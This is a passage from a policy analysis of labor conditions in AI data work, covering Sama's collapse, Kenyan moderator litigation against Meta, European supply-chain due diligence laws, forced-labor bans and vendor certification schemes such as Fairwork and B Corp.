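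On April 16 Sama gave 1,108 employees notice of redundancy. It said it had tried and failed to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In a statement quoted in TechMoran's *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi*, Sama said "a significant number" of them worked on the Meta contract, so losing one client also led to redundancies on other projects. The Slop, a small news site, quoted Meta as saying it had ended the work because Sama did not meet its standards.

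*Time* reported on November 9, 2026, that Sama, a certified ethical business, was winding down and selling its assets, and that it had blamed lawsuits in a letter to creditors (Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*).

Workers sued, Meta left and Sama collapsed, in that order, but the causes are uncertain. Meta kept buying annotation from Sama for about three years while Sama's former moderators were suing them both, so the lawsuits alone did not drive it away. The glasses reports came just before the pause and are a more obvious trigger. HapaKenya calls it speculation that Meta was retreating from legal and regulatory pressure.

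Even the reason moderation ended in 2023 is disputed. The moderators say managers first told them that Meta had refused to renew the contract, but Sama wrote in its redundancy notice that it had decided to concentrate on other work. Ongaya considered these explanations inconsistent. If Meta did refuse, its reasons are unknown. The liquidation also has at least two plausible causes, the expense of the lawsuits and the loss of a major client seven months earlier. A failing company may prefer to blame litigation.

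The evidence shows that Meta lost little by leaving. It changed moderation vendors in 2023 and dropped Sama's annotators in 2026, and neither decision is known to have disrupted its products. Years of litigation had not led Meta to drop Sama, but it did so within weeks of the public learning what footage the annotators had seen. This is a worrying precedent for a host state that wants to learn about AI through workers' access, because the workers who saw the footage were among the most likely to lose their jobs.

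### What an insolvent vendor means for a claim

When a company goes into liquidation, a liquidator sells its assets and divides the proceeds among its creditors. Kenyan insolvency law gives some priority to recent unpaid wages, but people claiming damages for trauma usually have to wait until secured lenders are paid and then share what is left. Liquidation also tends to halt lawsuits against the company, so the moderators may need permission to continue theirs against Sama.

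The claim against Meta now matters much more. If a court awarded the moderators $10 million and Sama's liquidator could pay 10 cents on the dollar, the moderators, as ordinary creditors, would collect $1 million from Sama.

- If only Sama is liable, the moderators get $1 million.
- If Sama and Meta are each liable for half, Meta pays $5 million and the liquidator pays $500,000.
- If they are jointly liable, the moderators can collect all $10 million from Meta. Meta could then ask the liquidator for Sama's share, and would recover very little.

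Joint liability therefore protects workers best when the vendor fails. Ongaya had called Meta and Sama joint employers, which pointed toward joint liability, but the Court of Appeal has overturned that ruling. It is again unsettled whether Meta employed the moderators, and most of the money at stake now depends on the answer.

It also matters which Sama company is liquidating. The company in the lawsuits is Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, whose parent is based in San Francisco. If only the parent is closing, the Kenyan subsidiary could remain a defendant, though probably without much money.

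A liquidation of Sama could help the claimants in one respect. Meta's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that Sama took full responsibility as Motaung's employer, which helped Meta. A liquidator has to look after the creditors and has no reason to protect a former client, so it might be willing to produce the contract with Meta if the contract shows that Meta controlled the work or promised to cover Sama's legal costs. But the managers who could explain how Sama and Meta worked together will be looking for other jobs, and someone will have to preserve the records.

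### Taking a Kenyan judgment to California or Ireland

If the moderators win, the Kenyan court can seize only Meta's assets in Kenya. Mutemi told the appeal judges that Meta earns revenue from Kenyan users through Facebook Pay and Facebook Marketplace, has key staff in the country and pays its digital service tax. Meta denies having any presence there. Kenyan procedure allows a winning claimant to collect from people who owe the loser money, so the moderators could try to intercept payments from Kenyan advertisers. Otherwise they would have to ask courts to enforce the judgment in California, where Meta has its headquarters, or in Ireland, where its European company is based.

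Under California's Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act, the state's courts must generally recognize a foreign judgment that is final and awards a sum of money, without retrying the case. Meta could object that the Kenyan courts were unfair, that it did not get proper notice or that the result offends California's public policy. Its best objection would probably be jurisdiction, because its connection to Kenya must have been enough to give the Kenyan court jurisdiction under California's standards as well as Kenya's. The moderators would have a good answer if they could prove that Meta supervised their work in Nairobi through its software.

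The statute excludes fines and penalties, and Meta's lawyers could argue that an award to the moderators is a penalty. The moderators are suing over violations of their constitutional rights, and Kenyan judges have said that awards in such cases are mainly meant to vindicate rights and deter future violations, not to compensate. Meta's argument would be weaker if the Kenyan court tied the money to lost wages and the cost of treatment.

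A Kenyan judgment is harder to enforce in Ireland. Under Ireland's judge-made rules, the judgment must be final and for a fixed sum, and the defendant must have been present in Kenya or have accepted the Kenyan court's authority. In the *Flightlease* case in 2012, Ireland's Supreme Court declined to adopt a looser test that would have required only a real connection between the dispute and the foreign country. Appearing in court merely to dispute its jurisdiction, as Meta has done so far, probably would not count as accepting its authority. A claimant would therefore do better to get a judgment against the American parent as well.

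Both systems are designed for money judgments. California's statute does not cover an order to provide psychiatric care or to give raters more time for each answer, so the state's courts could choose whether to enforce one. These are the orders that might change how a developer trains a model, and they would be the hardest to enforce abroad. A Kenyan court could fine Meta for ignoring such an order, but California would not have to recognize the fine either.

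### Ghana, Spain and the United States

Moderators elsewhere have had more success showing that the work made them ill than holding the developer responsible as their employer.

The Guardian reported in April 2025 that Foxglove and a Ghanaian law firm were preparing lawsuits over conditions at Majorel's office in Accra. Meta still faced the same campaigners after the work moved to Ghana, and they now had experience of suing it. But a Kenyan ruling would not bind Ghanaian judges, so the workers in Accra would have to persuade them separately.

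A Barcelona court ruled in January 2024 that a moderator's psychiatric illness was work-related. The moderator had checked Facebook and Instagram content for a subsidiary of Telus, a Canadian company that also supplies raters. The ruling strengthened the moderator's claim to sickness benefits but did not make Meta the employer. In 2025 Meta ended the contract, and Telus cut about 2,000 jobs in Barcelona. Meta could leave even though Spain has strong labor law and a well-funded court system.

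The largest payment has come from a US case. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to American moderators who had brought a class action, according to an AP story carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Most of them had worked for vendors. The settlement covered more than 11,000 people, an average of less than $5,000 each before legal fees. Facebook settled without a ruling that it was their employer, so workers in other countries can cite the amount but not a legal principle.

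American data workers began suing two vendors, Scale AI in late 2024 and Surge AI in 2025, arguing that the companies had wrongly classified them as independent contractors. A win could bring the workers back pay and overtime, but it would bind only the vendor, and a developer would notice only if the vendor raised its prices.

Unions may offer another route in Kenya. In June 2026 a Kenyan court ruled that outsourced workers may join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements at the workplace, according to Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. The ruling should help a contract cleaner in a unionized factory, but it does less for a data worker whose client has no unionized workplace in Kenya.

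### Whether any order has changed how a model is trained

No court order in these cases is known to have changed how a developer trains a model, and the Kenyan moderators did not ask for one that would. They complained that Meta's targets were inhumane, but the interim orders they requested were about jobs, terms, hiring, retaliation, medical care and immigration. Even if the companies had obeyed all of Ongaya's orders, SRT could have kept sending moderators up to 1,000 items a day. The order to keep experienced moderators might have improved decisions about posts in Amharic, and perhaps the automatic filters trained on those decisions, but nobody has measured this.

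The American settlement came closer because it changed how people did the work that produces labels. Facebook promised to change the moderators' software, for example by muting videos by default and showing them in black and white, The Verge reported in 2020. The changes were meant to protect moderators' health, and it is not known whether muting the videos made their judgments better or worse.

Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI development. Motaung sued six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Meta was still waiting for a ruling when Sama lost its annotation contract. By the time a judge found fault with the instructions for a particular model, the developer would probably have replaced that model.

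The Kenyan case most likely to affect an algorithm is about harm from Meta's product rather than employment, so the claimants do not need to prove that Meta employed anyone. In December 2022 the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, and two Ethiopian researchers sued Meta in Kenya's High Court over its role in Ethiopia's civil war. According to Nothias, they want the court to make Facebook demote viral hate speech and hire enough moderators who understand the languages and the region. Such an order would set requirements for both Facebook's ranking system and the people who moderate its content. In April 2025 the High Court rejected Meta's objection to its jurisdiction.

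## What supply-chain due diligence laws require of AI developers

A supply-chain due diligence law requires a large company to look for abuses among its suppliers and address any it finds, even if it doesn't employ the workers. This makes it much less important for workers to prove who employed them, as Kenyan moderators have spent years trying to do with Meta. A state can impose this duty on any developer that sells enough there. Moving the work from Nairobi to Accra doesn't remove the duty, because it applies wherever the developer's suppliers are.

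The EU's due diligence directive will cover the largest American developers from July 2029, including work done for them by a subcontractor's raters in Nairobi. It supports the fourth premise, that a state can bind the developer as well as the vendor, more strongly than the Kenyan cases do. Because the directive protects the raters, it would affect training only where a developer's methods harm them. Germany already has a similar law, but its government has taken most of the regulator's staff off enforcement.

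### How a due diligence law works

The company must first work out where in its operations and supply chain people are most likely to get hurt. A developer might conclude that the greatest danger is to raters who read violent text in countries with few labor inspectors. It then has to prevent the harm, for example by writing exposure limits into its contract with the vendor or by paying enough for the vendor to hire more people. It also has to remedy harm it helped to cause, give workers a way to complain, and report publicly on what it did. A regulator or a court can step in if it neglects any of these duties.

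These laws require developers to take reasonable steps to find and prevent risks such as post-traumatic stress disorder among raters in Nairobi. A developer doesn't break the law merely because a rater develops the disorder. Companies find this duty easier to accept than strict liability, but regulators find it harder to enforce because they have to judge the quality of a process.

The table compares the four European laws that matter most for data work. Its sources are the current text of *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026), GIZ's comparison of the national laws and, for Germany's threshold, a summary by Kloepfel Consulting.

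| Law | Companies covered | How far down the chain | Do services count? | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive (applies from July 2029) | EU companies with over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover; foreign companies with over €1.5 billion in EU turnover | Direct and indirect suppliers | Yes, including a service's development | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover; damages only under national law |
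| Germany's Supply Chain Act (2023) | Companies with a head office or branch in Germany and at least 1,000 employees there | Direct suppliers; indirect ones once the company has solid grounds to suspect an abuse | Yes | Fines of up to €8 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover; exclusion from public contracts |
| France's vigilance law (2017) | French companies with 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide | Subsidiaries, and suppliers with an established commercial relationship | Yes | Court orders and damages |
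| Norway's Transparency Act (2022) | Larger companies, including foreign ones that sell and owe tax in Norway | The whole chain | Yes | Prohibition orders and financial penalties |

Many descriptions of the EU directive, including GIZ's, are of the 2024 version. That version covered foreign companies with €450 million in EU turnover, set the maximum fine at no less than 5 percent, and made companies review their measures every year. In February 2026 the EU cut it back with *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as the Omnibus. Companies now have to review their measures at least every five years, and the EU removed a rule that would have let victims claim damages in every member state. The research center SOMO counted 2,907 companies above the new thresholds, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of them based outside the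 EU.

Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are far above the threshold of €1.5 billion in EU sales. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably exceed it too, since a developer that makes a tenth of its sales in the EU reaches it at €15 billion worldwide. The directive uses sales from two years earlier, and a company must exceed the threshold two years in a row, so a developer's EU sales in 2026 and 2027 will probably decide whether the directive covers it when it first applies. Mistral, the French developer, would be exempt whatever its sales because it has far fewer than 5,000 employees. A Chinese developer that gives its models away would also be exempt because it has few EU sales.

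Most vendors and platforms are too small for these laws to cover, as GIZ points out, but this matters less than it seems because the duty to look after the vendor's workers falls on the developer. The EU directive's list of protected rights includes "an adequate living income for self-employed workers", so a platform labeler with no employer could complain about pay. GIZ writes that the laws leave out self-employed data workers altogether, which is wrong for the EU directive.

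### A US developer, a vendor and a Nairobi office

Suppose a Californian developer earns €20 billion a year worldwide, €2 billion of it in the EU, and has 200 employees in Munich and 150 in Paris. It hires a San Francisco vendor with 600 employees, which subcontracts to a Nairobi office with 200. The Nairobi staff spend nine hours a day judging model answers about violence, with 40 seconds per answer and no counseling. One of them, Achieng, wants a slower pace and a counselor.

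The developer has branches in two member states, so under the EU directive its regulator is the one in the country where it earns the most, say Germany. The developer has to survey its suppliers using information it can reasonably get. Press coverage of Kenyan data work should be enough to identify the Nairobi office as a risk, and the developer then has to look at that office more closely. It may ask a company with fewer than 5,000 employees only for information it can't reasonably get another way, but it can ask for the records of Achieng's pace because only the vendor and its subcontractor have them. The vendor can protect its trade secrets, but it can't hide the subcontractor's identity or essential facts about the harm.

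Next the developer has to seek a contractual promise that the vendor will follow the developer's code of conduct and get the same promise from the Nairobi office. It also has to verify that the promise is kept, and may use outside auditors to do so. The directive gives suppliers some protection from having these costs pushed onto them. If the developer gets a promise directly from an office this small, it has to pay for the audit. If meeting the standard would put the office out of business, the developer may have to help with money or guaranteed orders. It may also have to change its own purchasing practices, for example by paying for more time per answer if its current price covers only 40 seconds.

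Achieng and her union can both complain directly to the developer. The developer has to act on a well-founded complaint, but it owes her compensation only if it caused the harm, alone or jointly with the vendor. She has a good case if the developer's instructions set the 40-second pace, but any compensation from the developer is voluntary if the vendor chose it. The developer therefore has a reason to leave the pace to the vendor, as it would have had under the overturned Kenyan ruling.

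The regulator can demand documents, order changes and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €600 million. The directive's rules on inspections cover only member states, so the regulator would have to rely on paperwork and testimony to learn what happens in Nairobi.

Achieng might also sue in Europe. *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* (Rühl, 2026) argues that member states should still create their own right to damages, since the Omnibus does not prevent them from doing so. Without special rules, European courts usually apply the law of the place where the harm happened, so a judge in Munich would probably decide Achieng's claim under Kenyan law. If Kenya passed its bill shielding companies from liability for their vendors, that law could defeat the claim in Munich too.

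Germany's act does not cover the developer, which has too few employees there. It clearly covers Amazon, which has tens of thousands. It may also cover the developer's customers. For a German carmaker that uses the model, the developer would be a direct supplier and the Nairobi office an indirect one. The carmaker would therefore have to act only once it had solid grounds to suspect an abuse there, which a detailed letter from Achieng might provide. Her pay claim would probably fail, because the act ties its standard for a living wage to the local minimum. Her complaint about pace is stronger, because the risks that companies must address under the act include inadequate protection against excessive mental fatigue from badly organized hours and breaks.

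France's vigilance law imposes no duties on the developer, which isn't French, but it could cover Achieng if her office belonged to a French outsourcing group. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris and bought Majorel in 2023, so the law covers the moderators in Accra who took over Meta's work from Nairobi. In that case France would regulate the vendor's parent company and have no direct influence over Meta.

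**Norway's Transparency Act** doesn't cover the developer either if it sells from abroad and owes no tax in Norway, but it does cover the developer's larger Norwegian customers. Anyone can write to them for information. Achieng could ask a Norwegian bank that uses the model how it deals with the risks to raters, and the bank would normally have to answer within three weeks. It could withhold trade secrets, but not what it knows about actual harm to people. The bank probably knows nothing about the work in Nairobi and would have to ask the developer. The developer could easily brush off that question from one customer, but perhaps not from a hundred.

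### Which training choices the laws touch

If the regulator sided with Achieng, she would get more time per answer, a limit on violent material and a counselor. More time might improve her ratings, though the evidence on deadlines is mixed.

The rest of the training process would stay the same. The developer could keep its instructions, use one rater per item instead of three, ignore disagreements and ship the model the same day without violating Achieng's rights. The directive requires companies to change their "design and distribution practices" where necessary to prevent harm. An ambitious regulator might apply that to the design of a rating task, but the change would still have to protect the rater.

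The directive also mostly excludes harm done by the finished model. A company's duties extend to its upstream suppliers, but downstream only to firms that distribute, transport or store its products for it, so they don't cover what customers do with the model. A lawyer could argue that releasing a dangerous model is part of the developer's own operations, which the directive does cover. But that reading would make the directive an AI safety law, and a court would probably expect lawmakers to have said so if they intended that, especially as the EU regulates AI models separately in its AI Act.

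The developer could also remove the harm of reading violent answers by replacing Achieng with a model that rates them. It already has reasons to do this, and a fine would add another. Raters who lose their jobs might disagree that this counts as prevention, and whether the model being trained gets safer depends on how well the replacement works.

A buyer state may have better access to information than a host state. If Kenya demanded to see raters' instructions, a developer could send its most sensitive projects elsewhere. The European regulator could still demand documents if the project moved to Accra or Manila, and its staff must keep what they learn secret. However, the regulator would be looking for labor abuses, and could learn that a rater has 40 seconds per answer without being able to tell whether her answers are right.

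The public would see much less, because companies subject to the EU's sustainability reporting rules don't have to publish a separate due diligence statement, and the Omnibus act lets them omit trade secrets and technological information from their reports. A developer would presumably treat its rating instructions as both.

Due diligence also lets companies address the most severe and likely harms first, and the EU directive protects them from fines for not having reached the less significant ones. Amazon, with its warehouses, clothing suppliers and delivery drivers, could plausibly give data work low priority. OpenAI or Anthropic would find that harder, because data workers are among the most obviously vulnerable people in their supply chains. The law might therefore put the most pressure on companies that do little besides AI.

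Even a willing company would have trouble. *AI and Human Rights*, from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with developers, describes decisions about data work as scattered across many teams inside a company. However, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, was building the nonprofit's guidelines on data work into advice on due diligence for AI. Norway's law is based on OECD guidelines, so this advice could eventually shape what Norwegian companies ask their AI suppliers.

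### Bans on goods made with forced labor

Some laws stop goods at the border instead of regulating companies. Since June 2022, the United States has presumed that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, a region in western China, involves forced labor, and has refused entry unless the importer proves otherwise. From December 2027, the EU will ban products made with forced labor anywhere in the world. The ban has no minimum company size, so it would cover developers too small for the due diligence directive.

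Either ban can affect a model only if the model is a product. The EU regulation defines a product as an item that has a money value, can be bought and sold, and was extracted, harvested, produced or manufactured. A model sold as a downloadable file might fit this definition, but a chatbot that people use through a website looks much more like a service. When the EU revised its product liability law in the same year, it explicitly listed software as a product. The forced-labor regulation has no such wording, which suggests that lawmakers had physical goods such as cotton and solar panels in mind.

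The US ban on importing products of forced labor covers "goods, wares, articles, and merchandise". In the 2015 *ClearCorrect* case, a US appeals court decided that "articles" in another part of the same trade statute meant physical things, not digital files sent over the internet. That ruling doesn't settle the question for forced labor, but it gives a company importing a model a good argument that the ban doesn't apply. Customs officers also have nothing to seize when a California company trains a model in the United States and buys ratings by email from abroad.

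The labor would also have to be forced, which the international definition describes as work that someone does under threat of a penalty and has not volunteered for. Low pay, a cruel pace and trauma aren't enough on their own, so the work of a typical rater in Nairobi, who took the job for lack of a better one and can quit, would not qualify. Some data work still might. Rest of World reported in 2023 that vocational students in China were labeling data in internships they needed in order to graduate. A worker whose manager holds their passport would have an even clearer case, and the trafficking claim in Daniel Motaung's lawsuit against Meta and Sama is an attempt to show similar coercion.

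Forced-labor bans are more likely to affect AI through its hardware. A server with parts made in Xinjiang is certainly a good, so customs can hold it at the port. This gives a state influence over data centers but not over how people rate a model's answers.

### What regulators and courts have done

Germany has the most useful record because its regulator, BAFA, has enforced a comparable law since 2023. The Bundestag's *Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2026), the government's answer to opposition politicians, gives recent figures.

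| BAFA's work on the Supply Chain Act | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints received in 2024 | 290 |
| Complaints received, January 1 to June 25, 2026 | 137 |
| Investigations of complaints opened in the same period of 2026 | 85 |
| Investigations of complaints closed in that period | 3 |
| Fine proceedings concluded, January 2025 to the end of May 2026 | 14 |
| Posts in the supply-chain department | 101 |
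| People actually working on the act | 40 |

The yearly rate of complaints is about the same as in 2024. BAFA closed three complaint investigations in 2026. It issued official advice to the company in one, rejected another and dropped the third. The government didn't disclose how many of the 14 fine proceedings led to a fine. According to the law firm ADVANT Beiten, BAFA opened such proceedings in 2024 only in "a few exceptional cases".

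BAFA completed 164 routine checks in the first five months of 2026 and found a breach in 14, or about one in twelve. It had planned around 1,100 such checks for 2025 but opened only 308, and new ones are now a low priority. In September 2025 the economy ministry ordered BAFA to stop examining companies' reports and to limit fines to serious allegations. The whole department has four lawyers, and BAFA temporarily moved 43 people to other jobs, including 19 to a subsidy program for electric cars.

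ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*, an investigation by German public television, found an internal letter in which the ministry welcomed using supply-chain staff elsewhere. Two people were running the department's eight units. Germany's supply-chain act was still in force in August 2026, and parliament had not voted on changing it.

This matters for AI because national regulators will also enforce the EU directive. A developer that earns most of its European revenue in Germany and has no single European branch would be supervised by a German authority, perhaps this one. Germany's governing coalition agreed in July 2026 to adopt the EU thresholds, which would leave about 150 companies covered, according to van Rinsum (2026), *Reformpaket der Koalition*. The current German act covers thousands.

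Workers often don't know that they could complain. Opposition members of the Bundestag have pointed out that companies don't have to disclose their suppliers and that BAFA doesn't publish a list of the companies covered. Someone sewing shirts may not know which German company sells them, and some data workers don't even know which platform owner they work for. GIZ found at its consultations in Africa and Asia that labor organizers and local policymakers knew little about the European laws.

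In December 2023 a Paris court ruled that the vigilance plan of La Poste, the French postal service, was inadequate, after a union complained about undocumented workers at its subcontractors. The court ordered La Poste to produce a better risk map and a proper way of assessing subcontractors, but refused to choose specific protective measures. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2025. A French judge who took the same approach to an AI developer would order it to assess risks to raters more thoroughly, but would let it decide how many seconds raters get per answer.

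The French law has also produced a case close to data work. In July 2019 Sherpa, a French legal charity, and UNI Global Union, an international federation of service unions, sent Teleperformance a formal notice that its vigilance plan did too little for its workers abroad. In December 2022 Teleperformance signed a global agreement with UNI on workers' rights, including the right to organize. By then it had another motive, because news a month earlier that Colombia was investigating conditions among its TikTok moderators had cut its share price by about a third in a day.

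### Do these laws improve conditions?

Supporters argue that the threat of a large fine changes behavior long before anyone pays one, and a simple calculation supports this. At the wages paid at Sama's Nairobi center, doubling the pay of the 200 raters in the example would cost about $720,000 a year. A developer facing a €600 million fine would find the raise worth it if it put the yearly chance of that fine at about one in a thousand. No company should expect the maximum fine for one badly run labeling project, but the raise would also help a developer avoid an investigation and the publicity.

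There is some evidence of this from Germany. Germanwatch's *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz?* (2026), a study based on 21 interviews, reports that companies have already cut compliance jobs and paused measures in their supply chains because they expect a weaker law. This suggests that the law had prompted them to take those measures. But Germanwatch is an environment and development group that campaigns for the law, and its study doesn't measure what happened to workers.

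In 2023, dozens of truck drivers went on strike at a rest stop near Darmstadt because a Polish company hadn't paid them. The German regulator, BAFA, called in the German companies whose goods the drivers were carrying, and the strike soon ended with the drivers paid. The sums were small, and the companies wanted their contracts fulfilled and had to answer to BAFA. A pay dispute on a data-labeling project could easily go the same way if the workers knew whose model they were training.

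Critics expect supply-chain due diligence laws to produce mostly paperwork, because a developer can meet much of its duty with risk maps, codes of conduct and contract clauses that vendors can renew each year without changing their practices. *Zwei Jahre Lieferkettengesetz*, a review of the German law's first two years by the Protestant aid organization Brot für die Welt, found hardly any effective remedy for people who complained. GIZ adds that the laws don't require the figures that would reveal poor conditions in data work, such as pay per task, rejected work or hours of exposure to disturbing material.

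Some developers have done part of this due diligence voluntarily. Silva reports that Microsoft assessed human rights in its AI supply chain and found low wages, unpaid labor and unsafe conditions among data workers. Google has guidelines for buying data work ethically. Neither company publishes enough for outsiders to judge whether anything changed. Still, Microsoft's assessment could matter legally, because a company that has documented a risk can't easily claim later that it had no reason to suspect it.

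The most closely studied law of this kind, the minerals provision of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, requires companies listed in the United States to investigate whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors, where armed groups profit from mining. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that, in the first year of reports, about two-thirds of the companies couldn't determine where their minerals came from.

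Studies suggest that the law harmed people in Congo. Many buyers stopped buying there, and for some months the Congolese government also banned mining in the east. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) estimated that infant mortality more than doubled in villages near the affected mines, probably because families lost income and access to health care. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) linked the law to a 44 percent rise in battles and a 28 percent rise in violence against civilians. In 2024 the GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It is hard to separate the law's effects from those of the mining ban and the war, but none of these studies found the improvement that Congress wanted.

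AI developers could react as mineral buyers did. Buyers found it cheaper to leave Congo than to find out which mines were clean, and a developer could find it cheaper to leave Kenya than to find out which vendors treat people decently. The parallel isn't exact, because armed groups can move from a tin mine to a gold mine but don't compete for control of data labeling.

The EU directive tries to prevent this. A company may suspend a supplier over an abuse only as a last resort, and must first consider whether leaving would hurt people more than staying. If it goes ahead, it must give reasonable notice and try to limit the damage. These rules apply when a company leaves because of an abuse, so they probably wouldn't stop a developer from ending a contract over price or quality, the sorts of reasons companies usually give.

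### Pressure to exempt American companies

The United States has been trying to get its companies exempted from the directive (CSDDD). *US wants EU CSDDD to apply only to EU firms* (Abdulla, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Washington was pressing the EU to limit the law's reach. In November, American business groups told US Senate leaders that the directive threatened the American economy and US sovereignty (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD*, 2026).

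In its 2025 trade deal with the United States, the EU already promised that the directive would not unduly restrict transatlantic trade, according to *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (García Esteban, 2026). China has meanwhile restricted the sharing of supply-chain information that European companies need to comply. García Esteban would like trade agreements to support due diligence. But only four of the agreements the EU has concluded since 2022 allow sanctions for serious breaches of labor or climate commitments, and those with Kenya and India do not. Sanctions in trade agreements are usually higher tariffs, which would not threaten an office that exports ratings, because tariffs do not apply to services.

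The Philippines, Malaysia and Thailand are negotiating trade deals with the EU while adopting forced-labor bans and due diligence laws. A Philippine due diligence law that covered services could make a large vendor in Manila responsible for labor conditions among its subcontractors and home workers. To bind the AI developer that hires the vendor, the law would need a threshold based on sales in the Philippines, as the EU's is based on sales in Europe.

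If the EU exempted American companies, its influence would depend on European customers. A German bank or carmaker large enough to fall under the directive would still have to consider the workers behind the services it buys. But the supplier would have no legal duty to answer its questions, and the customer may depend on the supplier more than the reverse.

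## Certification, labor audits and purchasing conditions

A purchasing officer in Oslo can't watch raters at work in Nairobi, so a labor condition in an AI contract depends on someone else's inspection. Inspections have a mixed record. The data-labeling company Sama held a well-known ethical certificate while its workers reported trauma, unpaid overtime and intimidation, and garment factories have passed inspections shortly before hundreds of people died in them. In Bangladesh, inspections became much more useful once clothing brands signed a binding agreement to pay for them and to help fix the problems inspectors found. An agreement for data work could copy much of this one, but a small country acting alone couldn't impose it on a frontier developer.

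### How the schemes judge a vendor

Fairwork, an Oxford University research project that has become a nonprofit certifier, scores data work companies on five principles covering pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Its second assessment of Sama (Fairwork, 2025) explains that each principle is worth two points. A company earns the first by meeting a baseline, such as paying the local minimum wage for every hour worked. It must earn that point before it can earn the second, which for pay requires a living wage. Researchers read contracts and policies, question managers and interview workers in confidence. The company sees a provisional score and can submit more evidence or change its policies before the score is final. A missing point means that Fairwork lacked proof that the company met the standard, not that it found a breach.

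The table also includes Appen's office in the Philippines, which Fairwork (2025) assessed separately, and two smaller vendors. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) covers Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company that gives labeling work to refugees. Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) covers Tinkogroup, an Estonian company whose contractors live mostly in Ukraine.

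| Vendor | Assessment | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sama | 2023, first findings | 0 |
| Sama | 2023, after 24 changes and promises | 5 |
| Sama | 2025 | 3 |
| Humans in the Loop | 2024/25, after 14 changes | 6 |
| Appen (Imus, Philippines) | 2025 | 4 |
| Tinkogroup | 2026, after 15 changes | Not disclosed |

The drop in Sama's Fairwork score from 5 to 3 doesn't show that its conditions got worse, because in 2023 Fairwork gave points for promises, and in 2025 it counted only those Sama had kept. Fairwork couldn't confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 promises. Some conditions had improved, including contracts, which now lasted as long as the project a worker was assigned to.

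Companies can also gain points by rewriting policies during the assessment. Tinkogroup adopted a health policy with exposure limits, addressed trauma in writing for the first time, and gave workers a right to refuse high-risk tasks. These changes are progress if managers follow the policy, but nobody has had time to check yet. Its contractors were still earning about 17,000 hryvnias ($387) a month, less than local estimates of a living wage. The assessment shows that an auditor can learn something about people who work from home. Of about 55 workers, 23 answered a survey and eight of those gave interviews, though the invitation came through the company.

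Platforms generally do worse. The Global Recruiter reports that only four of the 16 online work platforms in Fairwork's 2025 ratings could show that workers consistently earned the local minimum wage after costs.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with developers, has written guidance advising developers that buy data work to pay more than the local living wage, run a pilot before starting a project, choose suitable workers, test the instructions and communicate regularly with workers. A pilot could reveal that a three-minute deadline is too short to read a long passage, so this guidance is more likely than a wage rule to improve the labels. The Partnership on AI argues that treating data workers unfairly undermines the safety and quality of AI systems, but the evidence does not fully support this claim. The guidance comes with no inspections or scores.

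The code of the Responsible Business Alliance, a company coalition founded in 2004, comes from electronics manufacturing. According to GIZ, the code covers labor, safety, the environment and ethics, and extends to subcontractors. GIZ doubts that many businesses comply, because the code is voluntary and offers weak incentives. Most of the hazards it lists are factory hazards, such as chemicals, unguarded machines and poor dormitories. It normally limits work to 60 hours a week including overtime, a limit that would be far too high for someone reading descriptions of child abuse.

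B Corp certification covers a whole company. Under the old rules of B Lab, the nonprofit that runs the certification, a company needed 80 of 200 points across five areas, with no minimum in any of them, according to Linklaters' *B Lab updates B Corp certification requirements and makes significant changes*. A company could therefore pass with 10 points for its treatment of workers and 70 for everything else. The old certificate also relied on companies' own reporting, according to *Evolving B Corp certification* by the law firm A&L Goodbody. B Lab (2025) has replaced the total with requirements in seven areas, including fair work and human rights, so strong environmental performance should no longer make up for bad jobs.

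### What Sama's certificates missed

Sama became a B Corp in 2020 with 98.5 points and said at the time that it had excelled in the category for workers. When it renewed the certificate in June 2025, Sama (2025) announced a score of 118.4. Between the two certifications, its employees had labeled descriptions of abuse for OpenAI, its Facebook moderators had sued, and Fairwork had given it no points in a first assessment. Workers had told Fairwork about a "culture of fear", sexual harassment and software that monitored their screens. Four months after Sama announced the higher B Corp score, Fairwork settled on a score of 3 out of 10.

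Both scores could be accurate. Sama's announcement credited progress on governance, community impact and the environment, and listed a 17.1 percent cut in carbon emissions. A client that wanted to know whether raters were working unpaid would have learned much more from Fairwork. Workers told its researchers that they weren't always paid for meetings, for redoing tasks or for the extra time it took to hit their targets. Sama's calculation of a living wage also left out food for workers' dependents. Sama wouldn't let the researchers visit its offices or survey all its staff, so they found 32 workers through unions, academics and social media, a method that may overrepresent unhappy workers.

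Sama also cited a randomized trial by Atkin and Schoar. Vota reports that applicants who received both training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37 percent more per month than the comparison group. This is good evidence that the job paid better than the alternatives in Nairobi, but it doesn't show whether the work was traumatic or how long the job would last.

In 2022, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private investment, considered investing up to $10 million in Sama, mainly for the company's expansion in Uganda (IFC, *Summary of Investment Information*, 2022). The entry is now marked "Completed", but its text still describes the investment as under consideration. A development bank can make its money conditional on better treatment of workers, so this was a chance to question Sama about its labor practices.

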